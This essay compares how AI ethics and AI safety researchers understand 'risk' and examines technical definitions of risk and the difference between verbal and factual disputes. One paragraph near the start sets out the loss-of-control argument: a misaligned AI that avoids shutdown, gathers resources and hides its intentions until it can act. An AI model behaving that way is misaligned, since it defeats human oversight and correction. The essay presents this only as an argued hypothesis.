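# Present Harms, Catastrophic Risk and the Meaning of "Risk" in AI

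## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can hurt people and how to prevent it. AI ethics researchers concentrate on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of systems that companies and governments already use. AI safety researchers concentrate on accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially those involving highly capable systems. Both groups say they study the risks of AI. Since 2023 they have argued publicly over which of those risks deserve funding, legislation and media attention, and sometimes over whether the other group's risks exist.

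AI ethics and AI safety are separate research communities, though outsiders can easily take the names for synonyms. The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson did so until he took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Within months he told an audience that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival Judean liberation fronts in the Monty Python film. The mathematician Häggström repeats the joke in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) and finds it exaggerated, though truer than one might wish.

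### What each community calls a risk

AI ethics has its own conference, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. ACM's press notice *Thought Provoking Research on Societal Impacts of AI* (2023) describes it as a computer science conference with a cross-disciplinary focus. That focus reflects the community's origins, which Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology.

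Two examples illustrate its concerns. In a public statement of June 2023, FAccT scholars pointed to inaccurate or biased algorithms that deny patients life-saving healthcare. A few months earlier, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had pointed to workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of generative systems. Both cases involve an identifiable group of victims and an organisation that could be held to account.

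Safety researchers publish in more scattered places. Häggström's recommended reading for newcomers includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a handful of recent surveys, and he also relies on long reports by individual forecasters and documents from the AI companies. Much of the discussion happens on web forums such as LessWrong, which carried the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* the day the best-known safety statement came out in May 2023.

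Misuse is a typical safety concern. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, listed AI-designed bioweapons among the ways AI could endanger whole societies.

The other is loss of control, and the case for it is a chain of argument, which Häggström sets out. People can build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world, and can do so fairly soon. Unless its builders succeed in giving it goals that fit human values, it may end up with different ones. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. This could end humanity. Häggström concedes that the step about goals "is not literally proven", but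 thinks it is well enough supported that ignoring it would be foolish.

### The basic words

A harm is a setback to someone's interests or rights, whether actual or hypothetical. When an algorithm wrongly refuses a patient treatment, the refusal is a harm. A hazard is a source of possible harm, however unlikely. The same algorithm is a hazard from the day a hospital installs it, even if it never makes a mistake. Probability measures how likely the harm is, and for most purposes it should be given for a stated period. A 10 per cent chance of disaster within ten years is much more alarming than the same chance within a thousand.

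A catastrophic risk is the possibility of a very large loss, though authors and lawmakers set different thresholds for "very large". An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

That last definition is the safety community's. Bristow and colleagues note in their glossary that ethics researchers use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. A policy that destroys one town's livelihood would qualify in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed. It used to cover practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, an April 2023 guide to the factions. Bristow and colleagues object to reserving "safety" for extinction because that implies that a biased police system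 poses no safety problem for the people it wrongs.

### The statements of 2023

The dispute reached the newspapers through a series of open letters. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and Gebru and three of her co-authors on that paper replied three days later. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but rejected the rest as "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds. They said the letter had left out the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to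 a footnote that gave eugenics as an example of something "potentially catastrophic", because they saw eugenics as an actual catastrophe with a long and continuing history. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its single sentence called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" to reduce, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. The web page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explained that the statement was brief because people were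 already discussing many urgent risks but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already feel, and in it Hendrycks counted misinformation among the "immediate AI risks".

FAccT's organising committee and members of its community published their own statement about two weeks later. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported more than 150 early signers, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The list later passed 250. The text is short and milder than its reputation as a rebuttal suggests. The signers welcomed calls to develop AI in the public interest, recalled that their field had long anticipated harms from systems "of all levels of complexity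 and capability", and asked lawmakers to use the tools this research had already produced. They did not mention extinction. Gebru and her co-authors denied the risk of extinction outright, but they were responding to the March letter.

### The renewed quarrel of 2026

The dispute intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had worked for three years on the early stages of model training there and at OpenAI. In posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the probability of humanity ending within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and Hinton told the BBC that the figure was "not unreasonable".

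Three well-known replies followed within two months. They differ on the main point, though commentators could easily group them as complaints about doom talk.

Gebru founded an independent institute for AI research after Google dismissed her in 2020 over the paper on language models, as Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) recounts. Interviewed on 1 October for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she called the claims of existential risk overblown. She said executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves to escape liability under existing laws. The headline uses "existential risk" in the broad sense, to mean a failure of oversight. Even if she is right about the executives' motives, that does not settle whether the risk exists, since a company can profit from talk of a real danger.

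The science writer Philip Ball writes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine *Prospect* on 7 October, that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the numbers. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists defer to insiders because they assume that the makers of a technology know best. The complaint about deference has some force, because skill at training models does not by itself make anyone a good judge of what a society will do with them. Ball's own examples weaken his larger claim that the industry imposed the story of extinction. He names Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking among those who warned of it earlier. Neither ran an AI company, and Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

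"Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Axios in an interview published on 2 November (Mills, *Wharton's Mollick*, 2026). But he objects that extinction is "stealing all the attention" from matters such as jobs, where governments could still steer companies towards using AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. Mollick and Coxon could agree on the probability of every risk and still disagree about which ones should get public attention.

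Others declined to choose between present harms and catastrophic risk. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, published in the magazine *Current Affairs*, argued that AI threatens many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and that private companies should not hold such power in either case. The researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan had made a similar argument during the first round of the dispute, writing in *Time* in 2023 that belief in doomsday risks was no reason to stop talking about present harms. Hinton has called bias and discrimination urgent, but ranked the replacement of humanity by smarter machines as the more serious threat.

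### More than two camps

All this makes "two sides" a rough description, and Bristow and colleagues go further and call the division a false binary. In the stereotypes they describe, the ethics researcher cares about social harms, traces them to unjust institutions and regards recent AI progress as hype, while the safety researcher cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and takes the progress at face value. They argue that real people mix these positions. One person may think that AI is advancing fast and that AI companies hold undemocratic power. Another may doubt that machines will go rogue but still oppose the free release of powerful models. They also point to groups that fit neither stereotype, including security professionals, open-source developers and people in poorer countries whose priorities the usual debate leaves out.

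Their paper illustrates its argument with examples but contains no survey, so it cannot show how many researchers hold mixed views. It also omits some references because the topic is sensitive. But examples of mixed views are easy to find. Chan, who co-wrote the *Time* essay, was also the lead author of *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023). That paper appeared at the ethics community's own conference and discusses systems that pursue goals with little human direction, a central worry of safety researchers. Häggström says he has aspired to work in both fields, though his heart is in safety. The security specialist Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement, and a few months later his blog carried *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023), an essay that described far-future AI risks as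 sounding like science fiction. By September 2026 journalists had also recognised this mix. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, presents a range of competing voices rather than a clash between two.

The older labels, "near-term" for the concerns of AI ethics and "long-term" for those of AI safety, fit even less well now. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, so they aren't especially near-term. The labels also imply that safety researchers are more far-sighted than ethics researchers. Häggström proposed dropping the terminology because forecasts had changed. In 2020 the most respected forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake civilisation, had a median about thirty years away, but by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten. Coxon's 2026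 warning was about the end of the current decade, and most people expect racial bias in lending or policing to last longer than that.

### Four explanations of the conflict

If so many people share both concerns, the dispute may be heated partly because people mean different things by "risk", "safety" or "existential". They can then seem to disagree when they don't, and a dispute of that kind should fade once they explain what they mean.

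The dispute may be about facts. Bristow and colleagues dislike the ethics/safety binary, but they think one root difference is how likely people find it that AI will escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect systems capable of this to become possible if development continues, while ethics researchers generally consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Evidence might reconcile these forecasts, but redefining "risk" will not.

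People who agree on every forecast could still disagree about which risks matter most because their values differ. Bristow and colleagues see safety research as mainly utilitarian, aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. They see ethics research as especially concerned with people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The two groups may therefore rank a small chance of everyone dying and a certain harm to a disadvantaged group differently, without either group making an error.

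The remaining explanation is competition for influence. The title of the essay on Schneier's blog refers to it, and Häggström considers the contest for attention and resources, real or perceived, the most visible feature of the conflict. Researchers can compete for funding or a minister's attention even when they agree about words, facts and values. The four explanations are compatible. It is an open question how much of the dispute each accounts for, and how much would remain if everyone agreed on what "risk" means.

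## What "risk" means in technical risk assessment

Engineers, toxicologists and insurers were measuring risk long before the debate about AI risk began, so their usage is a natural place to look for a neutral meaning of the word. They use it in several ways, of which most risk analysts prefer expected harm. But that measure has well-known weaknesses, and some critics think that no measure of risk can be neutral.

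### Five meanings of one word

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), lists five common technical meanings and illustrates them all with smoking. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face, smoking is itself a risk to health, and the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50 per cent. The list fits AI just as well. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to sort job applications, and the tool sometimes rejects qualified women whom it would have accepted if they were men. With invented figures, people might talk about its risks like this:

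| "Risk" means | Example |
|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not happen | "Unfair rejection is one of the risks of automated hiring." |
| The cause of such an event | "The training data come from a mostly male workforce and are a serious risk." |
| The probability of the event | "The risk that the tool unfairly rejects a qualified woman is 2 per cent." |
| The expected value of the harm | "A thousand qualified women apply each year, so the risk is 20 unfair rejections a year." |
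| The situation of someone who decides knowing the probabilities | "We know the error rates from a large trial, so buying the tool is a decision under risk." |

Probability and expected value can move in opposite directions. Suppose the supplier halves the error rate to 1 per cent, but the employer grows and now attracts 5,000 qualified women a year. The probability that a qualified woman is unfairly rejected has halved, but the expected number of unfair rejections has risen from 20 to 50. A manager could correctly report that the risk has fallen or that it has risen, depending on which measure they use.

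In the last meaning, which comes from decision theory, people decide "under risk" when they know the probabilities and "under uncertainty" when they know them only roughly or not at all. Hansson points out that, strictly speaking, only dice, coins and similar textbook devices give clear cases of decisions under risk. The employer's trial used old applications, and next year's may be different, so calling the purchase a decision under risk simplifies the problem by treating the trial's error rates as exact.

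Outside technical work, "risk" loosely means the possibility that something bad will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) cites linguistic evidence that the technical definitions have had almost no effect on this everyday usage. The 2023 statement on extinction used the word in this everyday sense, without giving a probability or a measure of severity.

### Expected harm

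Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the seventeenth century, but risk analysts began calling them "risk" only with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some analysts accept no other. For a list of possible harmful outcomes numbered from 1 to n, the formula is:

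expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Each p is the probability of an outcome and each s its severity. Analysts often measure severity in deaths. Kristin Shrader-Frechette's entry *Risk assessment* in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998) gives the example of dichloromethane, a common solvent. With normal lifetime exposure, the average person has an annual probability of 0.0000041 of dying from a cancer caused by the solvent. Among a million people, that comes to about four deaths a year.

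A hiring tool rarely causes deaths, so the severity of its harms has to be measured another way. Suppose that it causes 20 unfair rejections a year and also stores applicants' files, with a 1 per cent chance each year of a leak exposing 5,000 of them. The expected number of leaked files is 50 a year. To add rejections and leaks together, someone has to decide how bad a leaked file is compared with an unfair rejection, because the formula doesn't specify this. If a leaked file is a tenth as bad, the expected harm is equivalent to 20 + 5, or 25, unfair rejections a year.

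The main argument for using expected harm is that it predicts actual harm when there are many separate cases. The philosopher Niklas Möller illustrates this in *The Concepts of Risk and Safety* (2012) with a country where heart attacks kill about 400,000 people a year. A treatment that lowers the expected toll by 100,000 will lower the actual toll by about the same number. This follows from the law of large numbers, which states that the average result of many independent trials approaches the expected value. An organisation that keeps choosing the option with the lowest expected harm should therefore do the least damage in the long run.

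The argument weakens when the cases are few or depend on each other. Employers who each rely on their own managers will make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but a thousand employers who buy the same AI model may all reject the same applicant.

A single event may have no long run over which outcomes average out. Möller imagines a choice between two medicines. Medicine A has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, and medicine B has an even chance of killing 30. Otherwise, neither kills anyone. The expected toll is 10 deaths for A and 15 for B, so A has the lower risk by the usual definition. Many sensible people would still choose B because it can kill at most 30. Möller concludes that expected value is an inadequate measure when the possible harm is extreme, such as human extinction. Some analysts respond by giving large accidents extra weight.

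### Lists and curves instead of a single number

The engineering consultants Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), wanted to keep the information that expected value throws away. They found "probability times consequence" misleading, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing whenever the products match. In their view a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible course of events gives a triplet of answers, and the risk is the whole set:

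R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

In their notation, s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage it would do. Without the probabilities, the scenarios and damage describe the hazard. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

Kaplan and Garrick turn the list into a graph by plotting, for every level of damage, the probability that the damage will be at least that great. For Möller's medicines, the curve for A stays at 1 in 100,000 up to a million deaths, while the curve for B starts at one half and drops to zero after 30. The curves cross because A is less likely than B to kill a few people but more likely to kill a great many. Kaplan and Garrick say that risks with crossing curves are clearly different, but that nobody can readily call one of them bigger. An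 analyst can still reduce each curve to a single number by assigning a value to every level of damage, but this loses a great deal of information.

Analysts are usually unsure of the probabilities too. Kaplan and Garrick therefore replace the single curve with a family of curves, each marked with a degree of confidence. For the hiring tool, "2 per cent" would become something like "we are 90 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 4 per cent". Their approach is still in use. Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) cites them and describes risk by a probability distribution over outcomes.

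A list of scenarios can omit accidents that its compilers didn't think of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study said they were worried about such omissions. Kaplan and Garrick propose adding a category for all other scenarios and estimating its probability from the fact that none of them has happened yet. We can weigh that fact with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. If unforeseen accidents happened independently and about once a year, the chance of ten years without one would be roughly 1 in 22,000, so ten such years are strong evidence against that rate. If they happened about once a century, the chance would be 90 per cent, so ten years without one would be very little evidence against that rate.

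This is a serious limitation for AI, because companies replace their models within months, before any model builds up a long record. The method can still assign a probability to unforeseen accidents, but that probability will depend mostly on the analyst's initial assumptions.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) borrow a different approach from research on natural disasters, which divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, exposure is the people and property it could reach, and vulnerability is how easily they come to harm, which depends on factors such as shelters and evacuation plans. If any of the three is absent, there is no risk. Disaster researchers often count the probability of the eruption as part of the hazard, whereas Kaplan and Garrick define hazard without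 it.

The three philosophers of technology offer this account to show where a risk comes from and so where someone could reduce it. They do not mean it to replace the definition by probability and severity, which the European Union's AI Act also uses. A system that detects skin cancer is risky mainly because of the hazard, since a missed tumour can kill. A recommender system, which selects the videos or products that a website shows, does less harm to each person but reaches nearly everyone online, so exposure matters most. Social robots for older people or autistic children usually work with a few people at a time, and most of their errors are breaches of social rules, so the concern is the vulnerability of their users.

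Applying the scheme to the hiring tool shows differences in risk that an error rate does not capture. Exposure grows when a hundred firms adopt the tool instead of one. Vulnerability is higher in a town with a single large employer, where a rejected applicant has few other places to apply. The supplier could reduce the hazard by correcting the model, regulators could reduce exposure by limiting the tool's use, and employers could reduce vulnerability by offering applicants a human review.

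General-purpose systems are harder to analyse because users keep finding new uses for them. Zanotti and colleagues suggest releasing such systems to a limited number of people first, which reduces exposure while researchers watch for problems. They admit that some risks may appear only when a whole society uses the system, so a small trial would miss them.

### Why no measure is neutral

So far the disagreement has been about how to combine probabilities and consequences. A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to decide what to count. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff goes through the decisions analysts make before they measure anything in *Risk* (1989), a guide to such controversies for the US National Research Council.

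Risk analysts choose which harms to include. An analysis that counts only one kind of harm favours technologies that do a little damage of many kinds over those that do a lot of one kind. A hiring tool that rejected every qualified woman in the country would score close to zero if the analysis counted only deaths.

Analysts choose what to count as part of a technology when they assess its risks. Fischhoff reports that much of the anger in debates over energy concerned whether to include the risks of the back-up power that some sources need. Similarly, an assessment of a language model that covers only its users leaves out the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering its output.

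Risk assessors choose how broadly to define the hazard. In an example from the National Academies, chemists could assess only dioxins, a narrow class of compounds, or all of the thousands of organochlorines, which include dioxins. Toxicology can inform that choice but cannot determine it.

Even when the harm and the boundaries are settled, the choice of unit can reverse the result. Fischhoff illustrates this with coal mining in the United States, an example he takes from the analysts Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson and that Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) also use in *Science, Values, and Risk*. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. The two measures diverged because each miner produced much more coal. In a hypothetical mine, 1,000 workers dig a million tons a year and two of them die. Later, 450 workers dig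 the same amount and one dies. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 1, but deaths per thousand workers have risen from 2 to about 2.2.

Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton suited a national point of view, because the country needs a certain amount of coal, but that a labour leader might care more about deaths per employee. The choice of measure could also matter for hiring tools. If the rate of unfair rejection falls from 2 to 1 per cent of applications, but each job-seeker must send 30 applications instead of 10, unfair rejections per person rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

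When an analysis includes several kinds of harm, the result also depends on how much weight each kind gets. "Defining Risk" (Fischhoff, Watson and Hope, 1984) applied this idea to six energy technologies and found that their order of riskiness changed with the definition of risk. Suppose hiring tool A causes 20 unfair rejections a year and an expected 50 leaked files, while tool B causes 30 unfair rejections but stores no files. If a leaked file is a tenth as bad as a rejection, A's total harm equals 25 rejections and B's equals 30, so A is safer. If a leaked file is half as bad, A's total rises to 45 and B is safer, even though the probabilities and the number of victims are the same.

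Values can also affect the estimates themselves. Scientists usually demand strong evidence before they announce an effect, which protects them against false alarms but makes them miss some real effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect, where it is better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to take off with a faulty engine. An auditor who tests a hiring tool on 200 men and 200 women might find that it passes 50 per cent of the men and 46 per cent of the women. By the usual statistical standard, this gap could easily be due to chance, so the auditor might report no significant bias. Someone more worried about overlooking discrimination than about accusing a supplier unfairly could reasonably ask for a different standard.

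Shrader-Frechette's entry divides philosophical criticism of quantitative risk assessment into two kinds. Epistemic criticism concerns whether the techniques are adequate and whether the evidence supports the causal claims. Ethical criticism concerns whether an assessment neglects fairness in who bears the risk, the informed consent of those people, due process, or the rights of future generations. Discounting can neglect future generations, because an analyst who discounts future harm by 5 per cent a year counts a death a century from now as less than a hundredth of a death today.

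Only some of these ethical criticisms bear on measurement. A discount rate changes the calculated size of a risk. Consent, as Möller sees it, affects whether imposing the risk is acceptable, not how large the risk is. The applicants never agreed to let software judge them, and that may be a good reason to object to the tool, but their agreement would not change its error rate. Critics who ignore this difference between risk assessment and risk evaluation make assessment look more arbitrary than it is.

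### Risk as a thick concept

Möller thinks that values are also part of the meaning of "risk", which would make it what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example. Calling people cruel describes how they behave and condemns it. "Right" evaluates but describes very little, since kindness to a stranger and, as many people believe, fighting a just war can both be right. "Water" only describes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, philosophers were interested in such concepts partly because they seemed to shed light on whether facts and values are distinct.

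Möller had already placed risk and safety in this class in his doctoral thesis, *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009). The word "risk" is descriptive because it implies that harm is possible, and a risk is greater when the harm is more probable or more severe. The word is also evaluative because calling something a risk normally gives a reason against it. People planning a picnic talk about a 50 per cent risk of rain, while a farmer in a dry summer will more naturally call the same probability a chance.

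Möller argues that the factual part of risk cannot be separated from the value part, because values help decide which events to count. He asks whether it is safer to drive or to fly between two cities. If the records favour flying but many of the road deaths were suicides, driving may turn out to be safer once those deaths are excluded. The physical harm in a suicide can be identical to the harm in an accident, so an analyst cannot decide whether to include suicides by measuring the harm. Most people would probably leave them out, because they want to know how likely they are to die when they don't want to. AI analysts face a similar choice when they decide whether criminals' use of a language model to write malicious software is part of the model's risk.

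An analyst could reply by stipulating a definition, such as deaths per million kilometres excluding suicides, and then only the facts would be left to establish. Möller agrees that nobody can fault a coherent stipulation as such. But he objects that people who ask which journey is safer want an answer in their own sense of the word, and the stipulated measure may answer a different question. That seems right, but it shows only that an analyst cannot claim to have measured *the* risk of driving, not that anything is wrong with the figures. A CORDIS *Final Report Summary* on a research project that developed this account similarly says that risk cannot be reduced to description alone, but that its evaluative side does not threaten its objective side.

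### The realist reply

Kunreuther and Slovic go much further. They accept that dangers are real but write that "there is no such thing as 'real risk'". They argue that people invented the concept to cope with danger and that even a nuclear engineer's estimate comes from a model full of assumptions and judgements. They compare risk to a game. Games may have opponents, time limits or winners, but no feature is essential to all of them. Similarly, probability is one attribute of risk among others, such as fairness and whether people accept the risk voluntarily, and the rules depend on which "risk game" people are playing. Slovic's *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) adds that whoever controls the definition of risk controls which solution looks rational.

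A realist can agree with nearly everything in this argument except the conclusion. Values determine which measure people choose, but the facts determine the result. In the coal mine example, a minister and a union leader may prefer different statistics, but each can look up the other's, and their disagreement changes neither deaths per ton nor deaths per employee. Similarly, Canada is larger than India in area and smaller in population, but nobody concludes that countries have no real size. People invented the concept of risk, but they also invented the kilogram, and a sack of flour still has a definite weight in kilograms.

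The judgements in an expert's model are also weaker evidence that risk is subjective than Kunreuther and Slovic suggest. Experts can misjudge how often a valve will fail, and years of operation may prove them wrong. Möller describes expert judgements in such cases as subjective estimates of objective probabilities, which seems more accurate than saying there is no correct answer.

Standards of evidence are a harder problem for the realist. One answer is for the auditor to publish the range of gaps compatible with the test of 400 applicants, from about 6 percentage points in women's favour to about 14 points against them, and let readers judge by their own standards whether the hiring tool is biased. Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves gives a similar range for accidents.

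This removes some of the auditor's values from the result, but not all of them. Hansson argues that people cannot keep every uncertainty open at once, so they have to treat many things as settled, and that what they treat as settled should depend on the stakes. He might check a revolver and say he knows it is empty, but still refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. The auditor has likewise assumed that the applications were genuine and the sample typical. A careful auditor can list some of these assumptions, but never all of them.

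The realist reply is also less secure for events that have never happened. Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of belief, so for them risk depends on what the observer knows. A man who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox sees no risk in reaching for his letters, but someone who saw the snake go in does. Yet they insist that two rational people with identical evidence must assign the same risk. That is plausible for turbines, because records from many similar power plants would lead people with different starting opinions to similar estimates. No such records exist for machines that escape human control. Two people could read all the same papers, start from different assumptions and reach very different probabilities of extinction, and many theorists of probability would call both of them rational. So even though there is a fact about whether the catastrophe will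 happen, it is much less clear that there is a single correct probability for it today.

The claim that risk measures are value-laden is therefore true in a limited sense. Facts alone don't determine whether to count deaths or lost jobs, or whether to measure per ton or per worker, and these choices can reverse a ranking. Values also have some influence on estimates, especially where evidence is thin. But there are still facts about risk, and an employer who says that a hiring tool treats men and women alike may be wrong about them.

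If the choice of measure depends on values, it matters whose values are used. Shrader-Frechette, in the companion entry *Risk* (1998), lists who should define and evaluate risk, and by what rules, among the main ethical issues in the field. The US Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer proposed a small central group of experienced civil servants to make risk regulation consistent, because he thought public misunderstanding was driving regulators to spend heavily on negligible dangers. Kunreuther and Slovic objected that more technical analysis cannot settle conflicts of value and may inflame them. They preferred procedures like those for siting waste facilities in which residents can investigate the proposal, negotiate terms and refuse.

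Both proposals have merit, because experts have authority over the measurements but not over the choice of what to measure. In AI, that choice can settle the argument in advance. Human extinction scores zero in a count of recorded harms, while hiring discrimination scores close to zero in a count of expected deaths. Each community can therefore find a measure that almost excludes the other's main concern, even when all the figures are correct.

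## Telling a dispute about words from a dispute about facts or values

Two people who measure risk differently may disagree about the world, or only about what to call "risk". In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a test in which they stop using the contested word and see whether they can still state a disagreement.

### How the test works

Chalmers begins with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side from him. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it and then behind it, because the squirrel always keeps its belly towards him. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were, so once people separate the two meanings they have nothing left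 to argue about.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. Astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet agree about its size and orbit, and it is hard to find anything left for them to dispute if they can't use the word "planet". By contrast, people who argue about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer usually disagree about whether he stabbed his ex-wife, and they can say so without the word "murderer".

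A remaining disagreement counts only if it is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, Chalmers suggests asking whether reasonable people who agreed on the remaining question, whatever their answer, would then also agree on the original one. For example, two researchers who argue about AI risk may also disagree about the date of a conference, but agreeing on the date wouldn't resolve their argument about risk.

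Many arguments are partly verbal. In a 2026 interview, Gebru called claims of existential risk overblown, but the headline used "existential risk" to describe a failure of oversight. Chalmers recommends giving each meaning of a disputed term its own subscript. Existential risk₁ could have the narrow sense, which concerns humanity as a whole, and existential risk₂ the broad sense used in the headline. Hubinger could then accept that unaccountable executives are an existential risk₂ without changing his estimate of the chance that humanity will end. The subscripts would remove the disagreement about words, but Gebru would still reject his estimate of how likely extinction is.

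Chalmers argues that once people agree about everything else, the question of which of the two is *really* existential risk can only be about how a community uses its words. Linguists may care about the answer, but no one will learn more about AI from it.

### Two assessors and a table

Suppose a foundation has a million dollars to spend on AI and asks two assessors, Ana and Ben, for advice. Neither may say "risk". Instead, each fills in a table of what could happen in the next ten years. With invented figures, Ana's looks like this:

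| What could happen | Probability | Who would suffer | What a million dollars would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software unfairly rejects qualified women | Certain | 100,000 women | Pay for audits that prevent 2,000 rejections |
| Workers who filter AI output develop post-traumatic stress | Certain | 3,000 workers, mostly in poor countries | Pay for shorter shifts and counselling that prevent 200 cases |
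| An AI system escapes human control and kills everyone | 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion people | Pay for research that lowers the probability by 1 in a billion |

If Ben fills in the table differently, the dispute is factual. He might accept the first two rows but put the probability of extinction at 1 in 20, and think a million dollars of research would lower it by 1 in a million. The research would save an expected 8,000 lives by his figures and 8 by Ana's.

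The last column matters because people can agree on how bad a problem is but disagree about whether money helps. Without that column, Ben might seem to care less than Ana about discrimination when he only doubts that audits work.

Different figures in the tables may not explain the whole dispute. To check, each assessor can say what they would fund if the other's figures were right. If Ana would switch to the research and Ben to the audits, they disagree only about the facts. If Ana would fund the audits whatever the figures, they disagree about values as well. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, found that the disagreements were mainly about causes and predictions, not morality. But the podcast's guests were leading optimists and pessimists about AI, so the result may not apply to ethics and safety researchers.

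If Ben accepts Ana's table but would spend the money differently, their dispute is about values. Ana might choose the audits because a company is wronging these women now. Ben might choose the research because he thinks 8 expected lives matter more than 2,000 unfair rejections. More data wouldn't settle this. But the dispute is only about values if both of them really accept the table. If Ana turns down the research because she doesn't believe anyone can know a probability to within 1 in a billion, she is disputing a figure in the table.

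Their disagreement about the money, however, seems to be more than verbal. Ana says the foundation ought to fund audits, Ben says it ought to fund research, and they have only one cheque to write. If they may not use "ought", "should", "better" or any similar word, they can't state this disagreement, which would normally be a sign that it was verbal. Chalmers makes an exception for such cases, because some words may be so basic that no others can replace them, and people may still disagree when they have no other way to say so.

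Finally, suppose they agree on the table and on how to spend the money. Ana still says discrimination is the biggest AI risk, while Ben says it isn't a risk because it is already happening. He uses "risk" only for things that may or may not happen. This dispute is about words, and they can end it by talking instead about harms that are certain and harms that are only possible.

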